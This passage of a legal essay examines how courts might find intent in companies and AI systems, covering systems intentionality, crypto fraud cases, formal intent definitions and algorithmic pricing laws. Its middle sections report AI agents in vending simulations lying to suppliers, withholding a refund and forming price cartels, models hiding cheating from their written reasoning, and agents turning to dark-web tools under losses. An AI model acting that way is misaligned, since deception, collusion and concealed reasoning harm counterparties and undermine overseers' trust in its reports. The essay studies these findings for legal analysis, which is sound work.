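Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, offers a way to find a company's intent without first finding a guilty individual. Under her theory of "systems intentionality", a company shows what it intends through the systems, policies and practices it adopts and keeps. Suppose the shop's chatbot regularly promises customers ninety days to return a coat, and the shop logs their complaints, refuses the refunds and does not correct the chatbot. On Bant's theory, a court could infer from the arrangement as a whole that the shop intends to mislead its customers, even if separate teams run the chatbot, answer complaints and handle refunds, and none of them knows everything that is happening.

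Two Australian judges drew on this theory in *Productivity Partners v ACCC*, which the High Court of Australia decided in August 2024. Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online vocational courses. The government paid the students' fees, and students repaid it through their taxes once they earned enough. The college used to phone new students to confirm that they wanted to enrol, and to withdraw inactive students before they became liable for the fees. It dropped both safeguards in 2015. According to Johnson Winter Slattery, a law firm, the college claimed and kept about A$54 million for students who were unsuitable or did not realise what they had signed up for.

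The Australian Consumer Law bans unconscionable conduct in trade, and the High Court held that the college had broken it. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains that the regulator did not have to show that the people in charge wanted students to end up with useless debts. The executive in the case, Blake Wills, was liable only because he knew the essential facts, but he did not need to know that those facts made the conduct unconscionable.

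Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, two of the court's seven judges, went further in separate opinions and discussed how a company can have intentions and knowledge. According to the University of Western Australia's list of Bant's activities, both cited her model and reasoned consistently with it. In *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, an email to other lawyers, Bant (2024) argued that their reasoning could apply across civil and criminal law. She is an interested party, and the case did not depend on finding an intent to harm students. Still, the law firm Sparke Helmore now tells clients that a court can infer a company's intentions from its systems.

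The main objection is that a system may show a pattern nobody chose. People at the college decided to remove safeguards that existed because of the risk to students. But nobody at the imaginary fund chose to push up the benchmark, so an observer who inferred that purpose from its program's trades would be wrong.

Bant can reply that the theory also covers systems a company keeps. A single night of odd trades could be an accident, but a firm that runs the same program unchanged for a year and collects the profits has made the pattern part of its business. This reply is convincing if the firm had the information and ignored it, or if the relevant facts were scattered among its staff, as they were at the shop. It is much weaker if nobody had any reason to look. A firm cannot decide to keep something it has not noticed, and calling its failure to look "intent" seems to punish negligence as if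 it were something more serious.

### Software as part of the company's mind

In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis (2020) treats the program as part of the company's thinking. He draws on a philosophical thesis that a mind includes anything that sufficiently assists its thought, even outside the skull. If a salesman looks up every customer in a card index, he uses the index as part of his memory. Diamantis argues that algorithms play the same role for companies, which increasingly use them to decide whom to lend to, what to charge and when to trade.

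He is concerned that the law equates a company's misconduct with its employees' misconduct. He wrote on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that if this rule stays the same, companies that replace employees with algorithms will become immune from most liability.

The fund shows how his theory differs from Bant's. Its program has data linking the fund's purchases to a higher benchmark and a more valuable contract. If the program is part of the fund's mind, the fund could count as having that information as soon as the program does, even if no employee looks at it. The fund would then gain nothing by not looking. But it might also be responsible for something that no reasonable person there could have discovered, so the objection to Bant's theory applies even more strongly to this one. The theory also has to explain how a court would establish that the fund was trying to raise the benchmark, rather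 than just that it had information about it.

It is also unclear where the company's mind ends. A hotel that rents pricing software relies on it to decide what to charge, but so do its competitors, and it would be strange if one program were part of all their corporate minds. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) later proposed a more practical test. A company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls and substantially benefits from it, and is then liable for harm the algorithm causes as it would be for harm caused by a human employee. That would cover the fund, which trains its own program and keeps the profits. The hotel benefits from higher room rates, but the supplier mostly controls how the software works, so the hotel may not count as employing it.

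In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Perrier (2025) tries to make the idea of an extended mind measurable by proposing formal metrics of what a company knows. Auditors could use these metrics to produce evidence for a court to assess.

### Can someone deceive a program?

The same problem can arise on the victim's side. Fraud usually requires a false statement that could influence someone's decision, but a person may take money from an automated system without dealing with a human.

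Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that ran on smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically. In October 2022, he built a large position there that would gain value if the price of Mango's token, MNGO, rose. He then drove up the price by buying MNGO on other exchanges. Mango's software valued his position at the new price and let him borrow other customers' cryptocurrency against it, and he withdrew what he had borrowed. In 2024, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

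In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions. Two failed because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), the links to New York included a customer in Poughkeepsie who had tried and failed to withdraw his MNGO. The judge did not consider the failed withdrawal an essential part of Eisenberg's own conduct. Prosecutors could still bring those two charges again.

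Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the evidence did not show that he had made false representations to Mango. His position was worth what the software calculated at the market price at the time, although he had caused that price himself. Mango's software checked only the price. A human lender might have asked why the token had suddenly shot up, and Eisenberg might then have had to lie.

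WeirFoulds, a Canadian law firm, reads the decision more broadly, as holding that he could not have made a false representation because the smart contract was automatic. That rule would be surprising, because someone who types a stolen card number into an online shop also deals only with software, yet most people would say he has deceived someone. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a false representation to a machine can count even if no human is involved.

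The way Mango's software worked did not make everything Eisenberg did lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Subramanian judged the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, not by what Mango's software allowed. Prosecutors have appealed the wire fraud acquittal, arguing that Subramanian "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

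In the second case, the alleged victims used trading bots. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds on Ethereum, the network on which people trade ether. The bots were programmed to profit from the order in which the network processed transactions. Prosecutors said the brothers planned for months to lure the bots with bait transactions, then exploited a bug in the widely used software MEV-Boost to drain the bot owners' accounts.

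DL News reports that lawyers at the brothers' 2025 trial clashed over the prosecution's argument that the brothers could be guilty "even if they didn't know" that their actions were illegal. After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, the jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025).

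On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted them. She found no evidence of any material misrepresentation in how they had exploited the bug, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She wrote that the question was not whether their conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not charged them under. She also noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did.

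Michael Coscia placed decoy orders on a futures exchange, aimed at other traders' algorithms, and a jury convicted him of fraud as well as spoofing. An order on such an exchange implies that the trader is willing to trade, so Coscia's orders could mislead a program as well as a person. It is harder to say what the brothers' transactions implied, or to whom, because the network's software processed them as valid and no rule prohibited them.

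## Could a machine's own goals count as intent?

Nobody at the imaginary fund set out to raise the benchmark, but its program kept buying shares in the window because doing so was profitable. Many people would say the program itself was trying to raise the benchmark. If a court could treat that as intent, it might not need to find a guilty person at the fund. The court would first need a definition of intent that works for a program, and evidence of whether this program meets it.

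### A definition from criminal law

Ashton built his definitions from English and American criminal law and wrote them so that they do not require a human brain. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action could bring the result about.
4. It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it estimated was less likely to cause it.

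The agent also directly intends any step necessary to reach an intended result. It obliquely intends a side effect if it believes the side effect is almost certain to follow, either from the action or from the success of the plan. Suppose the man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money uses a bomb with only a one in ten chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they are almost certain to die if his plan works, so he obliquely intends their deaths. The same is true if undercover police sold him a dud, because only his own estimate counts.

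The fund's program meets the first two conditions because it could have bought nothing and it can infer the benchmark from the value of the contract.

The third depends on how the program works. A program that plans ahead using a model of the market might predict that buying 100,000 shares will raise the benchmark by 10 cents. A program that learns purely by trial and error may have only a score for each action and predict nothing about the benchmark. Ashton thinks such programs still plan implicitly, because the scores reflect later rewards.

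The program meets Ashton's fourth condition because it could have stayed out of the market, which was less likely to raise the benchmark, even though its stated aim is profit. This seems too broad. An honest investor who buys 100,000 shares also knows that her order will push up the price, and she could have bought none, so she too would directly intend the higher price.

The rule about necessary steps better distinguishes the program from the investor. The program's purchases make money only by raising the benchmark, so the higher benchmark is its means to the profit. The investor, by contrast, would prefer that her order not move the price at all.

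The program's purchases also harm strangers whose contracts lose money when the benchmark rises. A human trader who knew about those contracts would obliquely intend the losses, but the program does not, because it has no information about the contracts.

### What if the benchmark had already risen?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. They compare the value of acting with the value of an alternative, usually doing nothing, while holding the outcome where the action would have put it:

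value of acting ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome already achieved

If this is true, the agent has no reason left to act once it has the outcome. With the figures used earlier for the fund, the comparison looks like this:

| | Trading | Contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy in the window | −$20,000 | +$50,000 | $30,000 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Do nothing, but the benchmark rises 10 cents anyway | $0 | +$50,000 | $50,000 |

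If the benchmark were going to rise anyway, the program would do better by not buying, so it intends to raise the benchmark. It does not intend the trading loss, because it would still do better by buying if it were going to lose the $20,000 either way.

This simple version fails when either of two outcomes would be reason enough to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and either death would be reason enough for him. He would still plant it if either one alone were certain to die anyway, so the simple version implies that he intended neither death. Under the full definition, an agent intends the outcomes in the smallest set that would remove his reason for acting if they were all certain to happen anyway. For Louis, that set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

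The same fix could catch traders who would have bought anyway. Suppose the program expects to make $40,000 on the shares and another $50,000 on the contract. It would still buy if the benchmark had already risen, but not if it already had both gains, so under the full definition it intends to raise the benchmark. DRW, the trading firm that beat the CFTC in court, was in a similar position. It believed its contract was underpriced and also stood to gain from its own bids.

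Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent always treats side effects as unintended, which the criminal law does not. Ashton points out that, under their definition, someone who bombs an aircraft does not intend the passengers' deaths if those deaths are a side effect of the bomber's aim.

The result can also depend on how an expert describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who pulls the lever intends the man's death if a single variable covers both the collision and the death, but intends only the collision if the two are separate variables.

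This matters for the fund because the CFTC's traditional test requires intent to create an *artificial* price. An expert who treats "the benchmark rises" and "the price is artificial" as separate variables would conclude that the program intended only the rise, since a genuine rise would be just as profitable. An expert who uses one variable for both would conclude that the program intended the artificial price too, and the mathematics does not determine which expert is right.

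### Acting out of habit

Both definitions fit a program that predicts the results of its actions better than they fit one that looks up the action with the highest score. Ashton and Franklin argue that the second kind can have intent too. They use the philosopher Antony Duff's account, in which a person intends a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This account doesn't require a plan. We call many habitual actions intentional, such as braking at a red light.

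A work that Ashton and Franklin cite reveals a weakness in the comparison with habit. In it, the philosopher Markus Schlosser accepts that habits can be intentional, but only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A driver who stops at red lights out of habit once decided to do so, whereas the fund's program never made a comparable decision about the benchmark.

Habit also complicates the earlier test of removing the contract to see whether the program stops buying. If the contract is not among its inputs, a program that has finished learning will keep buying, so the testers would have to retrain it without the contract. If the retrained program never learns to buy in the window, that is good evidence that the contract's gains taught the original program to do so, but it doesn't show whether the original represents the benchmark in any way.

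### When does a program lie?

Intent is also part of the definition of deception. Ashton and Franklin describe a definition from a 2021 study by the philosopher Markus Kneer. Under this everyday definition, which is simpler than the legal test for fraud, an agent deceives if it presents something false as a fact, knows it is false, and intends the other person to believe it. Kneer notes that the intent element is more controversial than the other two.

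Ashton and Franklin report that Kneer's study also found ordinary people were comfortable describing algorithms as deceptive. Their own experiments found only small differences in how people ascribed intent when the actor was an algorithm. These findings suggest that jurors would understand a claim that a program lied, but not that they would want to punish the program or would be right about what it knew.

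The counterfactual test can apply to the third element. A program intended to change the listener's belief if it would not have made the statement without that effect. Knowledge is harder to define for a language model, which may have seen both the truth and the falsehood in training. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement about a price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

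The text a model is working from is better evidence of knowledge than the newspaper's old articles were in *Sullivan*, because the model processes that text each time it writes. But models sometimes miss or misstate parts of it, so one wrong figure could still be a mistake.

### The vending machines

Andon Labs tests AI agents by giving each one $500, a simulated vending machine, and a simulated year to make as much money as possible. In "arena" games, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can write to each other.

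In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but not received, and the competitor matched it. If that supplier had been real, this would have looked much like fraud.

In another run, the model calculated in its written reasoning what prices to propose. It then emailed a supplier a price list that it attributed to its previous distributor, in which every figure was 78–80% of what it had actually paid. Comparing the reasoning with the email makes an innocent mistake very unlikely.

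An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar but then did not pay. Its explanation, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, was that "every dollar matters". The model also coordinated the price of bottled water with a rival. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that the model lied to customers about refunds and colluded on prices.

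Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised at one point that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar coordination by proposing to split up products or set minimum prices. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, although it still lied to suppliers.

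These were simulations, and at least one model took that into account. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". English law judges an attempted crime on the facts as the defendant believed them. If a program's beliefs counted in the same way, an agent that mistook real customers for simulated ones might have a defence. Ashton anticipates the related problem of a program avoiding a finding of intent because it misjudged what its actions would cause.

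### Can a court trust the reasoning?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that doesn't mention an improper aim is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

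Companies can also make the record of a system's reasoning less informative without meaning to. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks, it learned to stop writing about it but often kept cheating. A firm that trained its pricing agent never to write about collusion might likewise remove the evidence without stopping the collusion.

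An incriminating record is more useful, especially if the model wrote it before acting. Such a record is much better evidence than the "confession" that Robby Starbuck got from Google's AI after the event. But a court should still ask whether the reasoning affected the action. Fish and colleagues showed one way to check this when they replaced their pricing models' plans with a single sentence and the prices changed.

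Researchers can look for evidence of a model's purpose by changing the scenario and observing what it does, without relying on the model's own explanation. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, often leading them to harmful options such as dark web activities. If an agent turns to an illicit tool only when it is losing money, that is evidence that it used the tool to recover its losses.

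In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) tested an agent for persistence, which courts often treat as a sign of purpose in people. They told it to build a small web server, then sabotaged its work with missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. Because the researchers had set that goal, the result shows that the agent was pursuing its assignment but reveals little about whether it would adopt an improper aim of its own.

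Their other experiment is closer to the legal problem. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions, although nobody had told them to bluff. An AI coding tool designed, ran and initially evaluated both experiments with little human guidance, so the results need repeating.

A third kind of evidence is inside the program. Ashton considers this a great advantage over human defendants, because a jury cannot look inside a person's mind. He is right about the simplest learning programs, where an expert can read the score for each action from a table. A large neural network has no such table. Gervais and Nay cite research that found representations of space and time inside language models, but an expert witness would have to find something much more specific, such as a representation of the benchmark,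 and show that it led to the purchases.

### Is acting with a purpose enough?

Gervais and Nay argue that the law has never needed to know what intent feels like. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farmer signed an agreement to sell his farm, then said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay see intent as a tool for deciding which promises bind, whom to blame and which risks need closer control. In their view, a program's behaviour can be relevant to all of these even if the program isn't conscious.

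Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, similarly define intentionality by behaviour. They look for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and argue that the degree to which a system has these properties depends on how its developer designs it.

Some scholars would go further and hold the program itself guilty. Gabriel Hallevy proposed direct criminal liability for AI in 2010. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch have suggested that an AI could be culpable if it has goals, forms strategies to reach them, knows what the law requires and breaks it anyway. Opus 5's conduct looks rather like what they describe, since it remarked on the Sherman Act and then coordinated further.

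Police have already encountered a program that did something criminal. Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss art project, bought random items on the dark web for an exhibition, including ecstasy tablets. According to Ashton, a prosecutor first wanted to bring charges but dropped the matter once satisfied that nobody would sell or take the drugs. The case for finding a program guilty is weak when it chooses at random, but would be stronger if it chose drugs because they sold well.

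The case against blaming programs is that blame is for someone who can understand a rule and answer for breaking it. We expect a guilty person to explain herself, to accept or dispute the judgment, and perhaps to change. A language model can produce an apology, but that doesn't show that it understands what it did. Gervais and Nay agree with this objection despite their functional view of intent. They write that a program cannot be "punished, deterred, or shamed", and any financial penalty would fall on its developer or deployer.

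Courts fine companies even though companies, like programs, cannot feel shame. A fine works on a company because the people who run it can change how it behaves. Ashton acknowledges a related objection to comparing programs with companies, which is that companies can have guilty minds only because the people in them do. If punishing a program would work only by putting pressure on its owner, a court might as well deal with the owner directly.

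### The program's aim as a fact about the fund

Gervais and Nay reach that result by separating two questions that people often conflate when arguing about AI. Status is whether something is a legal person, with rights and duties. Attribution is how the law assigns conduct and intent to decide who is responsible. A program can matter for attribution without having status: "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." They treat governance, which includes insurance and regulation, as a third, separate matter.

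Under this approach, a court could find that the fund's program bought shares to raise the benchmark and treat that as a fact about how the fund traded. The fund would be the defendant and would pay any damages. The program would gain no right to own property, make contracts or sue.

To decide when a system's conduct should count as intentional, Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

- how far the system's behaviour went beyond its instructions
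- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting was

The fund's program scores highly on most of these factors. Nobody told it to buy in the window, it did so day after day, and finance is one of the settings that Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) consider risky in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*. But only the factors about initiative and persistence concern what the program was aiming at. An owner's inability to explain a system does not make the system more purposeful, so that factor is better understood as a rule of evidence, which would stop the fund from benefiting from its own ignorance. Lee, Ryan and colleagues caution that the factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test.

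Gervais and Nay also accept that a system's conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal one, where intent matters most. In criminal law, they would consider whether the people who deployed the program were reckless, rather than attribute the program's aim to its owner. That would not help against a program that learns to spoof, because spoofing requires more than recklessness. A court could instead treat the program's plan to cancel its orders as the firm's own intent, but it might then convict a firm whose staff had only failed to notice the spoofing.

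### Should the program be a legal person?

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons". Supporters of legal personhood for AI see it as a way to deal with harm that nobody intended, since there would always be a defendant.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart, so it need not include full human rights. A legislature might, for example, require an autonomous trading program to carry insurance and let injured traders sue it, without giving it freedom of speech.

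Making a program a legal person may protect whoever would otherwise be liable. Suppose the fund moved its program into a separate company with $10,000 in the bank. Even if a court established beyond doubt that the program had aimed to raise the benchmark, the people who lost money would have only $10,000 to share. Gervais and Nay warn that personhood could shift blame away from people who still have meaningful control. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, but the law could require the fund to insure its program without making the program a person.

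The economist Shruti Rajagopalan adds a historical objection in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She writes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but that they have always acted through human officeholders. A court can question, prosecute or replace those people. An AI agent can act without any such person, and granting it legal personhood would not provide a human officeholder.

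## Which laws already work without proof of intent?

Legislatures have mostly avoided asking whether a program can have intent. Some have instead changed what a plaintiff or regulator must prove. Older consumer laws and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, for example, judge conduct by its effect. Newer laws on AI and pricing software do this in several ways, but few completely remove the need to prove a state of mind.

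### California's common pricing algorithms

On 6 October 2025, California amended its antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, with effect from January 2026. The main amendment, AB 325, covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or other commercial term. The definition excludes a program that one hotel has built and only that hotel uses.

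Under the California Legislature's *AB 325*, nobody may "use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract", combination or conspiracy that illegally restrains trade. Someone still has to prove the contract or conspiracy, which the Cartwright Act already banned, so *AB 325 and SB 763* (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith) describes this as the "same prohibited conduct". An early draft would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped that ban, according to Morgan Lewis (2025). Under the draft, plaintiffs like those in Atlantic City could have won largely by showing that the software pooled the hotels' data, regardless of what the hotels understood about each other.

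AB 325 also has a coercion rule, which does not require an agreement between competitors. A person breaks it if he uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm and "coerces another person to set or adopt a recommended price" for similar products in California. A software company could therefore break the law by coercing a single customer.

The statute does not define coercion. Threatening to cancel the licence of a landlord who rejects a recommendation would presumably count. It is less clear whether a supplier coerces hotels by making it awkward to override recommendations and scoring each hotel on how often it does so, as Cendyn allegedly did. The rule might also suit a complaint like the one against McDonald's, whose franchisees allegedly face pressure to follow its pricing tool. But the definition of a common pricing algorithm refers to competitors' data, so the parties could again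 argue about whether restaurants of the same brand compete.

The coercion rule does not include a word such as "knowingly". But coercion usually suggests deliberate pressure, so a court might hesitate to find it if a program learned on its own that customers accept more recommendations when rejecting them is tedious.

The third change reduces what a plaintiff must allege to bring a conspiracy claim under California's Cartwright Act. The alleged facts need only make a conspiracy plausible. The complaint no longer has to include "facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action", in the words of the statute as quoted by Paul Weiss. Federal courts also ask whether a conspiracy is plausible, but they often dismiss complaints whose facts fit independent decisions equally well. The California rule covers all alleged conspiracies under the Act, including those that involve no software.

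AB 325's pleading rule makes it easier for plaintiffs to see defendants' documents and code, but does not change what they must eventually prove. The California tenants who sued Yardi got access to its source code and still lost, because the software did not pool landlords' data. AB 325 would not have helped them. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million.

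A suit filed in June 2026 against California petrol retailers has extended the dispute over pricing to fuel. A law based on agreement is hard to apply to petrol stations, because they post their prices on signs that rivals can read and follow without agreeing to do so. If each station used its own program to follow those signs, AB 325 would not apply. If the stations shared a program that used competitors' data, a plaintiff would still need to prove a conspiracy or coercion, but would not have to rule out ordinary price-following before seeing any evidence.

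### New York's unlawful agreement

New York's law covers only housing, but it relies much less on proof of an actual agreement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 16 October 2025, and it took effect that December. Multifamily Dive describes it as the first statewide ban on using pricing algorithms to set residential rents.

*New York Consolidated Laws, General Business Law § 340-b*, published by FindLaw, applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means it collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, processes them, and recommends rents or other terms. If a landlord sets rents based on those recommendations, this "shall be considered an unlawful agreement". A prosecutor need not prove that the landlord reached an understanding with anyone, because the statute treats the use of the software as the agreement.

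The landlord must still have acted "knowingly or with reckless disregard". The statute does not say what she must know, but the natural reading is that she must know, or recklessly ignore, that the recommendations come from software of this kind. That is much easier to prove than a conspiracy. Suppose a landlord reads in a supplier's brochure that its program analyses rents from other buildings in the area. If she then uses the program, she has the required knowledge, even if she has never thought about whether her competitors use it too. If the supplier instead told her that the program used only her own data, and she had no reason to doubt it, she would have a good defence.

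A separate provision of the New York State Senate's *S7882* (2025) applies to the software company and requires the same mental state. It prohibits anyone from knowingly or recklessly facilitating an agreement between landlords not to compete, including by supplying software that performs a coordinating function.

Unlike the rule California dropped, New York's definition does not distinguish between confidential data and rents that anyone can find online. Read literally, it could cover a landlord whose own program looks up rents on public websites and suggests what to charge, even though she could lawfully do the same work by hand from newspaper listings. This breadth makes the law harder to evade but also harder to defend in court.

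### Are rent recommendations speech?

RealPage challenged a similar ban in Berkeley, California, in April 2025. That November, it sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, arguing that the state law violated the First Amendment. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute", a name that recalls Judge Bea's comparison of hotel pricing software to a tax adviser.

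According to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), RealPage argued that New York's law restricts speech based on its content, viewpoint and speaker. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, and few survive it. New York Attorney General James replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and does not affect protected speech. According to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026), she considers a landlord's use of the pricing recommendations enough to create a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

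On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision of New York's law that applies to landlords. She treated the recommendations as commercial speech, even though software generates them (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized*). Restrictions on commercial speech face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between a law and its goals. Caproni thought the law would probably fail this test but called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

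New York's argument that its law regulates conduct is strong when a program combines competitors' confidential data. People nearly always use words to fix prices, but that does not give them First Amendment protection. The argument is weaker when a program reads public listings and suggests a rent to one landlord. A law limited to nonpublic data would probably fit its purpose better. California's ban is safer still because it covers an algorithm only when it is used as part of an illegal agreement or alongside coercion, but plaintiffs must therefore still prove most of what they find difficult to prove.

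A disclosure law has done better in the same federal court. In October 2025, a judge dismissed a trade association's challenge to another New York law, which requires merchants to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The judge found that the association had not plausibly alleged a constitutional violation, according to Orrick's *U.S. SDNY dismisses lawsuit challenging New York algorithmic pricing disclosure law* (2025). Courts are generally more tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose facts than of laws that restrict what they may say, but requiring a notice about an algorithm does not stop landlords from coordinating rents.

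Caproni's order is preliminary, so it does not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. James has asked her to reconsider the order. RealPage has urged her to stand by it, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

### The RealPage settlement

The US Justice Department has restricted RealPage's software without a new statute and without proving that anyone conspired. It sued RealPage in August 2024 and filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), making it a consent decree, which is a court order whose terms both sides have accepted.

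The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) has separate rules for running RealPage's rent-setting software and for training it. The software generally may not use confidential data from buildings with other owners to calculate a building's rent. RealPage may use such data to train the models that predict how many people will apply for a flat or renew a lease, but only if the data is at least 12 months old and not from a lease still in effect. The models also may not pick out geographic differences within a state, so they cannot learn what is special about one city's rental market.

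Other terms cover features that could push rents up or keep them aligned. One is a "guardrail", which limits how much a recommended rent can change from one day to the next. Suppose a guardrail let the recommended rent rise by 5% a day but fall by only 1%. A $2,000 rent that rose by the maximum one day and fell by the maximum the next would end at $2,079. The decree requires the limits to be the same in both directions, and the landlord chooses them. With a limit of 3% each way, the same rent would end at about $1,998.

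RealPage also may not impede landlords who want to reject a recommendation or reward those who accept one. It can still offer to accept recommendations automatically, but only within limits each landlord has set. At its meetings for software users, it may not discuss pricing strategies or market trends based on confidential data.

A monitor will check compliance for three years at RealPage's expense, and the Department can extend the monitoring by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview employees, inspect the program's code and obtain documents showing how RealPage trained its models.

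Under these terms, RealPage's compliance depends on what its software does rather than on what landlords agreed to. If the program uses a competitor's confidential rent when the decree forbids it, the Department can ask the court to hold the company in civil contempt. The Department does not have to show that RealPage meant to disobey, because the US Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949) that a lack of wilfulness is no defence to civil contempt. The court can also order further measures if the Department shows within five years that the decree probably did not fully fix the problem.

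Critics say RealPage got off lightly in its settlement with the Department of Justice. The company did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025), and it faced no financial penalties (The Real Deal, *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit*, 2025).

The missing fine is the weakest of these complaints, because the Department brought a civil case and fines under the Sherman Act are for criminal ones. Renters have received money through their own lawsuits against RealPage and large landlords. A federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's separate case against RealPage was still active when the judge approved the federal decree.

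The lack of a ruling matters more, because a renter who sues another software company cannot use the decree to prove that pooling landlords' data is illegal. The parties settled without a trial, and the decree states that it is not evidence or an admission on any issue of fact or law.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favours strong antitrust enforcement, doubts that the terms will work, because a landlord can still find out competitors' confidential rents and type them into the program. It warned that this exception could make the rule ineffective. The decree does leave this gap when the program calculates a rent, but the Institute overstated it by saying that RealPage could also use this data for training. The decree forbids that, and RealPage also may not pass on what one landlord enters to another.

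The Institute also worried that an ambiguous definition might let RealPage keep using data from all its customers and protect only landlords who do not use the software, which would defeat the purpose of the settlement. A court is unlikely to accept this reading, since the decree requires judges to interpret it in light of its aim of restoring competition, even where the wording is unclear.

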